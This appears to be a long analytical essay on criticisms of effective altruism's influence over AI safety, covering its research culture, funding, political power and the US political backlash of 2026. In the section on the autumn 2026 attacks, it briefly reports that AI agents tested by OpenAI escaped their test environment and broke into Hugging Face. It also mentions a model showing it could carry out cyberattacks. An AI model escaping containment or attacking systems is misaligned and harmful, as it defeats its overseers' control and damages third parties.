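Most critics inside effective altruism want the movement to reason better about AI. Critics outside it, including social scientists and AI ethics researchers, often doubt that such a small, like-minded group should have so much say over what "AI safety" means.

### How the community produces knowledge

In "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", published in the journal First Monday in 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community" with shared values and methods. They also studied the everyday work of alignment researchers, according to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they worked together.

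Ahmed and her colleagues looked at online community-building (web forums and career advice), forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They begin with an imagined computer science student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and follows safety research on the community's forums. The student then realises that the community behind these decisions also increasingly shapes how companies, academics, journalists and policymakers think about AI.

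Ahmed and her colleagues mainly argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, career advice sends newcomers to forums, where they read forecasts that make the work seem urgent. Some of them become researchers whose papers later forecasts draw on, and prizes reward essays on questions that funders have chosen. Members who take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations bring the same ideas with them. Ahmed and her colleagues think that money from the FTX Future Fund helped these ideas enter the mainstream in 2022, and that the community remained strong after the fund collapsed. In a later podcast, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed argued that the field keeps reproducing its own sense of urgency, and that much of that urgency comes from American fears that China will build AGI first.

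The study explains how beliefs about AI spread, but it doesn't test whether they are true. Climate scientists also train students, publish forecasts and compete for grants, and a sociologist could describe them in similar terms. Evidence that AI safety researchers ignore contrary results more than other researchers do would be more damaging. Ahmed and her colleagues aimed to describe one community in depth, so they have no comparison group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, note that there is hardly any equivalent research on AI ethics. Without such research, it is unclear which of these habits are peculiar to AI safety.

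### The distraction argument

AI ethics researchers study harms such as biased automated decisions, facial recognition errors and the mistreatment of workers who label data. Timnit Gebru is one of the best known. According to TIME, she lost her job as co-lead of Google's ethical AI team in 2020 after refusing to take her name off a paper about biases in large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

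In 2022 Gebru published an essay in Wired, "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'". Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, cite it for what they call the distraction argument. On this view, concern about unlikely catastrophes takes talent, money and attention away from harms that AI already does, mostly to marginalised communities, who have to wait for justice until a speculative future risk is dealt with. A related complaint is that nobody asks the people AI harms what they need.

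Whether AI safety takes money from AI ethics depends on where the money would otherwise go. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding AI safety, it would probably spend most of the money on its other causes and little on research into biased algorithms. The argument is stronger for things the two fields compete for directly, such as press coverage, university posts and lawmakers' time.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three survey experiments in which 10,800 participants saw different news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more anyway. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two. However, the experiments can't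 show how a parliamentary committee would divide its fixed number of hours between them.

Evidence from policy documents is mixed. Roytburg and Miller criticize the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence for governments, for concentrating on technical control and existential risk and largely neglecting bias and fairness. But Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Studying People to Study AI* that the report also called for better records of the harm from deepfakes and for experiments on manipulation by AI. Both requests concern present harms, so the report did not neglect everything that AI ethics researchers care about.

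Part of the dispute is about who may use the word "safety". In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider defining AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Gebru's work would then qualify as easily as Carlsmith's. But they argue that this definition conflicts with how AI safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

### Knowledge the critics say is missing

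AI safety researchers built much of their field outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that this freed them from academia's baggage but perhaps also cost them some of its strengths. Critics name several kinds of knowledge that the field has neglected, and each could have helped with a question that effective altruists were already asking:

- **Field research.** In 2012 Karnofsky and his readers could have learned something about how people would treat a "tool" AI's advice by watching doctors or loan officers use software that makes recommendations.
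- **Testimony.** Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. Bo and colleagues observe that this treats the rater as a source of training data and not as someone to study. Raters could explain what they do when both answers are wrong or they have no time to check, which would help researchers understand what the chatbot is learning.
- **History.** Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that a catastrophe of machine dominance would come nearer as machines became more capable. The worry is therefore much older than deep learning. A historian could help separate what people have learned from modern AI systems from what they already expected.
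- **Social science.** Researchers once assumed that people would work better with an AI system if it explained its decisions. Bo and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made people rely on the system too much and decide worse. Anyone who expects human supervisors to catch an AI system's mistakes needs to know this.
- **Safety engineering.** Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and they have to show that particular failures will not occur. Navaie argues that AI safety researchers need the same concern with worst cases, because a system that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time may fail disastrously in the rest. Only four of the ten alignment papers in his pilot study reported worst-case or adversarial results.

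These methods have limits. Navaie does not propose the aviation target for AI, because AI safety has no long record of past failures and no agreed list of ways a system could fail. Testimony is also less useful for assessing extinction risk than for assessing biased hiring software, because nobody has experienced human extinction.

Bo and colleagues tried to find out why AI researchers so rarely study people. They surveyed 93 specialists in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Thirty-two did mainly technical work, 26 combined social and technical research, 25 worked on governance and 10 on moral or philosophical questions. In every group, people valued interviews, experiments and fieldwork more than they practised them. Technical researchers favoured studying people less than those who did social research, and they collaborated least with other disciplines. Respondents saw less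 advantage in studying people when a harm had not yet happened.

The main obstacles were practical. On a scale from 0 to 4, participants rated lack of time at 2.6 on average, lack of funding at 2.3, and doubts about whether the methods suited their research at only 1.3. One interviewee had to give up a neuroscience experiment that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. A researcher can also finish a computer-only test in a few months, without recruiting anyone or applying for ethical approval.

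Some students said their supervisors had discouraged them from studying people. A theoretical researcher feared that colleagues would dismiss such studies as "'woman' research". Another interviewee thought people were too preoccupied with scale to see how much they could learn from ten careful interviews.

This evidence supports a milder version of the critics' complaint. Many researchers want to do this work, but cost often stops them. In AI safety, cost is only a partial excuse, because Coefficient Giving could pay for more of this work. The methods are probably less popular than the survey suggests, because most participants came through a conference that aims to bring safety and ethics researchers together, and those who volunteered for interviews were probably already interested in studying people.

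Bo and colleagues also warn against "human-washing", their term for adding human participants to a study mainly to make it look valid. If funders required every AI safety project to include interviews, human-washing would probably be common.

### Two philosophers on method

Alice Crary makes a more basic objection in *Against "Effective Altruism"* (2021). She argues that effective altruists try to judge the world from no particular standpoint, and that people can recognise some morally important facts only if they have the right experience and sensitivity. If so, testimony supplies missing numbers and may also show that the calculation measured the wrong thing. For example, it may have counted how many people an algorithm wrongly refused a loan but ignored that none of them could appeal.

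Leif Wenar's *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* (2024) is mostly about foreign aid. Wenar complains that charity evaluators advertise how many lives a donation saves but say too little about the harm aid can do, and that donors are not accountable to the people it hurts. Much the same criticism could apply to grants for AI safety. If a safety technique makes a chatbot easier to sell and so speeds up the race to build AGI, a funder should count that as a harm. Critics of 80,000 Hours made a similar argument about sending people to work at OpenAI.

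The philosopher Richard Chappell replies that such critics offer no other way to set priorities. A foundation with a limited budget has to choose which projects to fund, even if it refuses to compare them. This is a good answer to critics who object to comparison itself. It is a weaker answer to Wenar, because a funder can add missing harms to the calculation without replacing the method. Crary's objection is harder to use when deciding what to fund. Participatory methods from AI ethics are a partial solution. They let affected people help decide what a system should do and what counts as a good result. A funder could use them within a cause and still compare causes afterwards. But AI could affect everyone alive, so deciding whom to invite would be difficult.

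### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made a broader attack in a 2024 paper for *First Monday*. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents the paper as explaining why so many people want to build AGI. "TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians were an optimistic early group of transhumanists, singularitarians expect machines to surpass human intelligence, and modern cosmists hope that people will spread through space and merge with technology.

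At an event recorded in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that the acronym began as a convenience, because Nick Bostrom and others in the paper had ties to several of these movements and listing them all each time was unmanageable. For instance, Bostrom helped found longtermism, and his institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for many years. Gebru said she was mainly interested in the connection between AGI and eugenics.

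Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the effort to build AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. One connection is the biologist Julian Huxley, a supporter of eugenics who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. They also claim that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the eugenicists remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. They believe this leads to AI systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while the developers talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability.

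The usual objection is that the history of an idea doesn't settle whether the idea is right. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, both leading eugenicists, developed the statistics of correlation and regression, which researchers now use to detect racial bias in algorithms. That origin doesn't make the research racist. Similarly, Huxley's views have no bearing on whether an AI system might resist being switched off. This history can still suggest where to look for bias today, for example in how people define intelligence or whose future they imagine. But the claim that eugenicist attitudes persist needs evidence about what living people believe and do.

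Critics also object that the acronym groups together people who want opposite things. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to prevent the superintelligence that AI companies are trying to build, and 80,000 Hours asks people to press those companies to slow down. Many effective altruists care mainly about poverty or farmed animals. In its summary of the paper, Globaia adds that not everyone linked to these ideologies holds all the views, and that many people who work on AI don't know they are connected to the ideologies.

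A defender could answer that the two sides of the AGI dispute still share an important assumption, that AGI will bring either paradise or ruin and so matters more than almost anything else. Many people on both sides do assume this, and someone who rejects the assumption has reason to question both. But trying to build AGI is still very different from trying to stop it.

The paper's recommendation doesn't depend on the history. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which people can develop safety procedures, instead of a machine meant to do everything. Many people who fear a loss of control would also prefer narrower systems, and Karnofsky made a partly similar argument in 2012 when he favored tools over agents.

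### How separate the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model remove papers that were not about either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. The two fields were almost the same size, with 2,874 papers using only safety terms, 2,959 using only ethics terms and 609 using both.

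They then mapped who had co-written papers with whom, leaving out people with only one paper in the collection. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between two people in the same field. Their figures imply that of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between two safety researchers, 36 were between two ethics researchers and 17 were between one of each. If researchers had chosen partners without regard to field, about 50 of every 100 would have been between people in the same field.

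Some of this separation comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller classify authors by the subjects of their papers, so co-authors, who share at least one paper, are likely to end up in the same group. Two people who had published only on opposite sides can't have written a paper together, because it would count for both of them. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by randomly shuffling labels among authors, but this also breaks the link between an author's papers and label, so it can't correct for the problem. The authors were also more mixed than the headline figure suggests. Of the 4,564 with at least two papers, 51 per cent had both safety and ethics terms across their papers.

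Roytburg and Miller also describe the connections between the fields as fragile, because a few people hold them together. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure is 53 per cent when the field labels are assigned at random, so most of this concentration reflects how research networks usually look. The share of pairs of researchers from opposite fields who are linked by a chain of five or fewer collaborations is a better sign of a divide. That share was 16.9 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent for random labels.

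Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety, some of which came from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. An OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper on how much it discussed the other field and how far it combined ideas from both, and 95.4 per cent of the papers scored low on both measures. About 60 per cent of safety papers never mentioned AI ethics, and 75 per cent of ethics papers never mentioned AI safety.

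Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this large group "disengaged" and define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the dispute, but the scores can't show whether anyone refused. Someone writing about how a robot explores a room has no particular reason to discuss facial recognition. The scores are also uncertain. When the two researchers checked 272 papers by hand, they agreed with the model only moderately at first. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores.

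Outright rejection of the other field's approach was rare, appearing in 1.5 per cent of ethics papers and 0.3 per cent of safety papers. One of the ethics papers, from 2022, argued that people who fear losing control of AI assume the systems work well, when many then in use did not. This objection has weakened as AI systems have improved.

Neither study measured effective altruism itself. Many of the safety researchers in both collections work on ordinary technical problems, such as making image recognition more reliable, and may have no connection with the movement. The studies therefore show a divide between two research fields, but not how much of it effective altruists caused.

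### Problems that both fields work on

AI safety and AI ethics researchers often study the same technical problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both groups now work on deepfakes, on tricks that make chatbots ignore their safety rules, and on teaching AI systems human values. Safety researchers have developed ways for a system to learn from people's preferences, while ethics researchers ask whose preferences it should learn and what to do when people disagree. A company that trains a chatbot has to decide both how it learns preferences and whose preferences it learns.

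AI ethics and AI safety researchers have also both criticised how AI systems are tested. In one example Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give, ethics researchers complained that many benchmarks don't clearly define what they measure. Safety researchers found a similar fault in methods that try to read from a model's internal workings whether it treats a statement as true. These methods may detect something much simpler, such as whether the statement contains the word "not".

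A remedy for one kind of harm can cause another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for making language models less offensive also biased them against marginalised groups. A safety team that measured only offensive language would have reported an improvement and missed the bias, which an ethics researcher checking how the model treated different groups could have found before the company released it.

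Some effective altruists have wanted closer cooperation with AI ethics researchers. One EA Forum post, *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, says these researchers seem at times like natural allies because they also worry about a few companies having too much power over technology. The post calls Google's dismissal of Gebru unfair and says she deserves as much support as possible, but acknowledges that she had publicly called longtermism and effective altruism "bullshit".

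The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI now holds an annual conference for both AI safety and AI ethics. Some of the people Bo and colleagues interviewed appreciated it, but one said that safety groups still had the money and the presence, and another thought the 2026 attempt to bring the fields together hadn't quite worked.

More cooperation won't remove every disagreement. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable computers can run and change it. Safety researchers mainly worry that criminals or terrorists will misuse such models. Ethics researchers worry more about who controls AI and who can afford it, and open models make people less dependent on a few companies. A law against publishing powerful models would reduce the risk of misuse but increase dependence on those companies, so a government would have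 to decide which danger matters more.

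## Critics of its money and political power

Effective altruists spend money to influence decisions that elected governments normally make, such as whether companies may publish powerful AI models. Critics on the left and the right object that a small, unelected network is deciding matters that belong to everyone. The two sides object for different reasons and would give the power to different people.

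### Objections from the left and the right

In 2022 Carrick Flynn, who had worked at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford, ran for Congress in Oregon. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), he had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections, and a political action committee set up by Sam Bankman-Fried supported him with $11 million. One local called him "Mr. Creepy Funds". Flynn lost the Democratic primary. The magazine also criticized the movement more broadly, saying that its interest in the far future leaves decisions to a few technocrats.

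Left-wing critics mostly object to private wealth. In their view, rich donors decide which problems matter, and the people who live with the results have no say. They want the public to have more control over donors' fortunes and the AI companies.

Right-wing critics talk more about sovereignty and tradition. *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control*, an article in the right-wing newsletter The Dossier, accepts calculating what is right as a philosophy but objects when people treat the result as authority to override constitutional processes. A companion article, *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?*, complains that effective altruists rank usefulness above duties to family, God and country. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, has compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, Yáñez-Richards of the Spanish news agency EFE reports.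 Sankar wrote that in both, a small enlightened group claims special knowledge of the future and concludes that it must restrain everyone else for their own good.

### OpenAI's board in 2023

People with ties to effective altruism have held power over OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant in 2017 came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, who left the board in 2021. In November 2023, four of the board's six members voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

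Two of the four directors who removed Altman had links to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism's parent charity. The other two, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora, had no prominent role in the movement. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

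Many commentators concluded that effective altruists had tried to stop a dangerous technology. The law firm WilmerHale investigated, and OpenAI's summary of its findings, published in March 2024, attributed Altman's firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. Altman was running the company again by then, and OpenAI never published the full report. Toner said later that year that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and that board members had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Safety was therefore part of the dispute, apparently as one of several subjects on which the directors felt they couldn't rely on him.

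According to press reports, the board also approached Dario Amodei during the crisis about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined. This gives critics a better reason for suspicion than Toner's old job does. But Toner and McCauley could not have dismissed anyone without Sutskever and D'Angelo. The board was using a power that OpenAI's founders had deliberately given it, and it lost to the staff and investors in less than a week.

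### Fellows in Washington

In *How effective altruism, described by some as a cult*, Brendan Bordelon (2023) reported for Politico that the movement was influencing how the White House and Congress approached AI. Two months earlier, he had reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would get lawmakers to focus on distant catastrophes and to favour licensing rules that would benefit the largest AI companies.

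The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* also reports that two of Horizon's leaders had worked at a Georgetown University think tank founded by Jason Matheny, who sat on Horizon's advisory board. Matheny now runs the RAND Corporation, a large research institute. In October 2023 he told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming White House action on AI. His claim suggests that the influence was real, though he had reason to tell his staff that their work mattered.

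The strategy was public. In 2017, Matheny told an audience of effective altruists that government had many useful jobs for them and that even fairly junior staff could have great influence. Outside bodies, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, have also placed fellows in Congress for decades. But an office with no AI expert of its own still can't easily tell when a fellow's advice reflects a donor's priorities. Comparing offices that hosted fellows with similar ones that didn't would help show how much difference the fellows made.

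### The attacks of autumn 2026

The Pentagon had quarrelled with Anthropic months earlier. Singer recounts that in February 2026 the company refused to let the government use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement. An EA Forum post, *Department of War*, reproduces a Pentagon statement that accused Anthropic of hiding behind "sanctimonious rhetoric" and called its principles "defective altruism".

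In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. A week later, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He said that its researchers believed AI could kill everyone before the end of the decade, and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

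Three days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development to give people time to learn how to control it. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google broadly agreed. President Trump disagreed, telling Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, on 14 September that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that by the next day the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, over a picture of Trump saluting. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. On 17 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

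A week later, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, described an effort by Trump's allies to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". Axios also obtained an opposition research memo on effective altruism that was circulating in the White House. AFP calls it a White House memo, but according to Axios a Trump political adviser wrote it, so it may not have been official policy. The adviser called the movement globalist and cultish, and accused it of preferring "shrimp over families".

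David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, blamed the "Doomer Industrial Complex", a phrase he had used since at least November 2025 for a network of groups linked to effective altruism that campaign for stricter AI rules. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, attributes the administration's hostility to AI regulation mainly to fears of falling behind China and of a slowdown hurting the stock market. On this reading, attacking an unfamiliar philosophy was meant to discredit a much more widespread worry about AI before it led to legislation.

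### Funding links and claims of a plot

Many of the funding links are public. Coefficient Giving pays for much of the research on AI risk, for 80,000 Hours and for fellowships. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which support the advocacy group Encode AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk from AI. She traces over $1 billion to a small circle of donors, with Coefficient Giving by far the largest.

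Sacks used her map to argue that the donors had manufactured public distrust of AI. Eva Roytburg's *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025) quotes his main evidence, a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The donors' money does not explain that gap well. Stanford University's AI Index, which published the same two figures, gives 40 per cent for Canada and 36 per cent for the Netherlands. If American campaigners had made Americans unusually suspicious, people in those countries should be more optimistic than Americans.

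The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to use the Hugging Face attack, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. Most of its evidence is personal and financial ties. For example, two non-profits with links to effective altruism helped to organise the letter, and the founder of METR, which investigated the attack with Redwood Research, had started a student effective altruism society.

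Some of these ties mean very little. The article counts former romantic partners, accounts on the EA Forum, which anyone can open, and a job at the Roots of Progress Institute, which exists to promote technological progress. Even the genuine ties are weak evidence of a plot, because effective altruists paid for so much of the field that almost any group able to investigate the attack would have some. If an investigator was certain to have such ties given a plot and 90 per cent likely to have them without one, someone who gave the plot a 10 per cent chance should raise it to only 11 per cent.

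The timing of Coxon's announcement is better evidence. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread on X from an account that was less than a week old and had no followers. Three people shared the thread within 15 minutes, including Encode's general counsel and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Coxon had clearly arranged the interview beforehand, and he probably told some allies when to look for the thread. Companies and government departments routinely coordinate announcements this way to get attention.

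The newspaper's account shows that people with the same funders and friends took advantage of an attack that seemed to support what they already believed. It doesn't show that anyone planned the whole sequence, and it offers no message, document or witness that reveals a common plan. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without help from campaigners. One of the two bills that the newspaper treats as a response to the attack was an amended version of an earlier one. Coxon also publicly denounced Anthropic, which is supposed to be at the centre of the network.

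Many people outside the movement also worry about AI. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking him to have the most powerful new models examined and approved before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* examines claims that Humans First, the campaign behind the letter, began among effective altruists. Even if it did, someone still had to persuade the signatories, who had little reason to help the movement.

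### The charge of self-funding

The socialist magazine Jacobin argues that critics take effective altruism's principles too seriously. Judged by where its money goes, the magazine says, the movement has become "a playground and safety net" for a privileged group around the technology industry. It says AI safety grants pay for conferences, think tanks and fellowships whose staff already belong to the same community. One of its examples is Manifund, a fundraising body that hired Caroline Ellison, a former Bankman-Fried executive who had gone to prison for her part in the FTX fraud.

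A funder has to pay someone to do research, and the people who know most about a subject usually care about it already. Cancer charities, for example, pay oncologists without being accused of self-funding. The charge would be more serious if funders passed over better applicants from outside, or if grants did more for the recipients than for anyone else. Jacobin's totals can't settle this, because they show which causes received money but not who was turned down. But 80,000 Hours does recommend jobs at organisations that share one of its biggest funders, which makes independent reviews of the grants especially valuable.

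Jacobin also argues that AI safety fails the movement's own tests. It says the problem isn't tractable, because nobody has a reliable technical plan for making AI safe, and that the field is hardly neglected, because Anthropic is selling shares at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. The point about tractability is reasonable, though research can be worth funding before anyone knows how to solve a problem. But Anthropic's valuation is a poor measure of how much anyone spends on making AI safe, because investors value the company for the products it sells, and most of the money it raises will go into building AI.

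The New Republic calls longtermism in particular a "moral permission structure" for the very rich, because it lets them present getting rich as a step towards saving the future. Its main example is Bankman-Fried, who admitted to a journalist after FTX collapsed that his ethical talk had been partly a front. The magazine accepts that this isn't true of everyone in the movement, and that humbler donors often fund worthy projects.

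Some of the movement's largest donors are giving away most of their money, which a philosophy designed only to flatter rich people would be unlikely to call for. But a billionaire who gives 10 per cent keeps the rest, and even one who gives away everything chooses where it goes. If the state taxed the same money, voters would have some say in how to spend it. Effective altruists can answer that rich countries' governments spend very little on people abroad and have often neglected new dangers. That is a good reason to welcome the donations, but it doesn't give anyone else a say in how the donors use them.

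### The Economist's warning

The Economist, in an editorial reprinted by the Hindustan Times, is friendlier to the movement. It calls effective altruists' record of predicting rapid AI progress impressive and says they have a point about the risks. It thinks the Trump administration's attacks are too crude. But it fears that controlling AI will eventually give effective altruists great power, and that many of those in Silicon Valley believe only they can be trusted with it.

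An editorial in The Economist warns that a small group convinced of its own calculation could do what effective altruists fear AI might do, and pursue a single, mistaken goal very effectively. People who believe they are acting for trillions of future lives may find it easy to dismiss a neighbour's rights or opinions. The editorial mentions the French Revolution and Lenin, though it does not expect effective altruists to bring back the guillotine.

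Most effective altruists can't force anyone to do anything, so this warning applies mainly to those who run AI companies or write rules for them. Amodei's call for a slowdown partly answers it, since someone who thought only his own company could be trusted would have less reason to ask for outside control. But companies can ask for rules that protect them from competitors. Vice President JD Vance found it odd that AI companies were begging for regulation, and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Whether he is right depends on the rules, since a requirement that only the three largest companies could afford to meet would strengthen them, but an independent inspector with the power to delay their products would not.

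### Shares in Anthropic

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, also took part. Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic the next year, and the FTX bankruptcy estate later sold the stake. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy while he was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and now works at the company. Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote Open Philanthropy's main report on power-seeking AI, works there too.

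Some of these people have been open about their interests. Open Philanthropy disclosed on its page about the 2017 OpenAI grant that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, one of them her brother Dario. Karnofsky later wrote on his blog that he had a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife. Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle, according to press reports in 2025. But these disclosures are scattered across grant pages and blog posts, and there is no public register of who in AI safety owns shares in AI companies.

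At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 0.01 per cent stake in Anthropic is worth $150 million, and a safety scandal that cut the share price by 5 per cent would cost the owner $7.5 million. The owner therefore has a reason to go easy on Anthropic, or to support rules that hurt its rivals more, but much less reason to invent a danger that might lead a government to stop AI development altogether. This conflict of interest is stronger evidence for the left's suspicion that safety money protects the industry than for the right's claim that it pays for exaggerated fear. An investor might still welcome some alarm, because calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises it.

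Anthropic's share sale will make the problem more widespread. Torres (2026) predicts in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that the sale will bring the movement billions of dollars. Bull Moose Project, a right-wing campaign group, says Anthropic's founders have pledged $40 billion "to manipulate American public opinion". The founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, but they could give it to many causes, and the promise is not a plan to spend it on propaganda. Even so, organisations that test Anthropic's models may soon depend on donors who got rich from Anthropic.

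Disclosing a conflict of interest lets readers take it into account but doesn't remove the incentive. A funder could also keep people who own shares in a company out of decisions that affect it, or ask them to sell. An evaluator could refuse donations from employees of the companies whose models it tests. AI safety groups would lose some money and experienced advisers under these rules, but a reputation for protecting their donors' investments would harm them far more.

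The movement's opponents have interests too. Sacks's venture capital firm owns stakes in SpaceX and many AI start-ups, according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by the Hindustan Times. Government ethics rules made the firm sell some, but not all, of its AI holdings. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that other officials had privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation. They also said that Huang, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who are also unelected, had helped to stall a plan for an industry-funded regulator by talking to Trump directly.

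### Replies from the movement

Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them, and that it should explain them better. He sees the attention as a chance to open up. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can thought it was good that effective altruism has no leader or spokesperson, even though its story sometimes goes untold as a result. The lack of a leader makes a centrally directed plot less likely, but it also means that nobody is accountable for what the movement's richest members do. Explaining the ideas better won't fix that.

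Singer objects that the memo cites his most controversial ethical statements on other subjects without showing that they influenced effective altruism. He also thinks it exaggerates his importance. He worries most that Trump is turning AI safety into a partisan issue, as Trump did with climate change, and so making international cooperation impossible. His answer to the memo is fair, but he says little about whether a few donors should have so much influence, which is the objection that critics on the left and right share.

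Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that when rich people agree that a risk is serious, their agreement "isn't an argument against it". He also observed that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, not the fears the billionaires talk about. A writer for Talking Points Memo, a left-leaning news site, finds the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism absurd, and is uneasy that so many people who fear AI believe in them. But he similarly warns readers not to conclude from this that AI is safe.

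Shared funding can still affect how much weight agreement between organisations deserves. Suppose ten organisations warn that AI is dangerous, and each warning is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. If they reached their views independently, someone who was 10 per cent confident that the danger was real should become more than 99 per cent confident. If all ten merely repeat what one funder believes, they count as a single warning, and that person's confidence should rise only to 18 per cent. Real organisations fall in between, so Weiss-Blatt's map is useful even to people who reject the conclusions Sacks drew from it.

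Warnings from people with no stake in the movement are therefore especially informative. According to the Wall Street Journal, Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, pressed him to accept more oversight of AI, and Bessent feared that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banking system. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials in the spring by showing that AI could carry out such attacks, and the Hugging Face break-in added to their fears in July.

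## Has the community's judgement about AI been good?

Effective altruists have predicted how fast AI would advance, how AI systems would misbehave and how likely a catastrophe is. Enough time has passed to check many of their predictions about speed and some about misbehaviour. Nobody can yet check their estimates of the chance of catastrophe, although the case for spending on AI safety depends heavily on them.

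### The biological anchors report

Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast of AI progress was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model, using several comparisons with biology, or "anchors", such as the computation a human brain performs and the total performed by animal brains throughout evolution. She then estimated how quickly developers would get access to more computation, and how quickly better algorithms would let them do more with the same amount. Together these give the growth of "effective compute", and transformative AI becomes possible when effective compute reaches the amount required. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gives the report's median date as about 2050.

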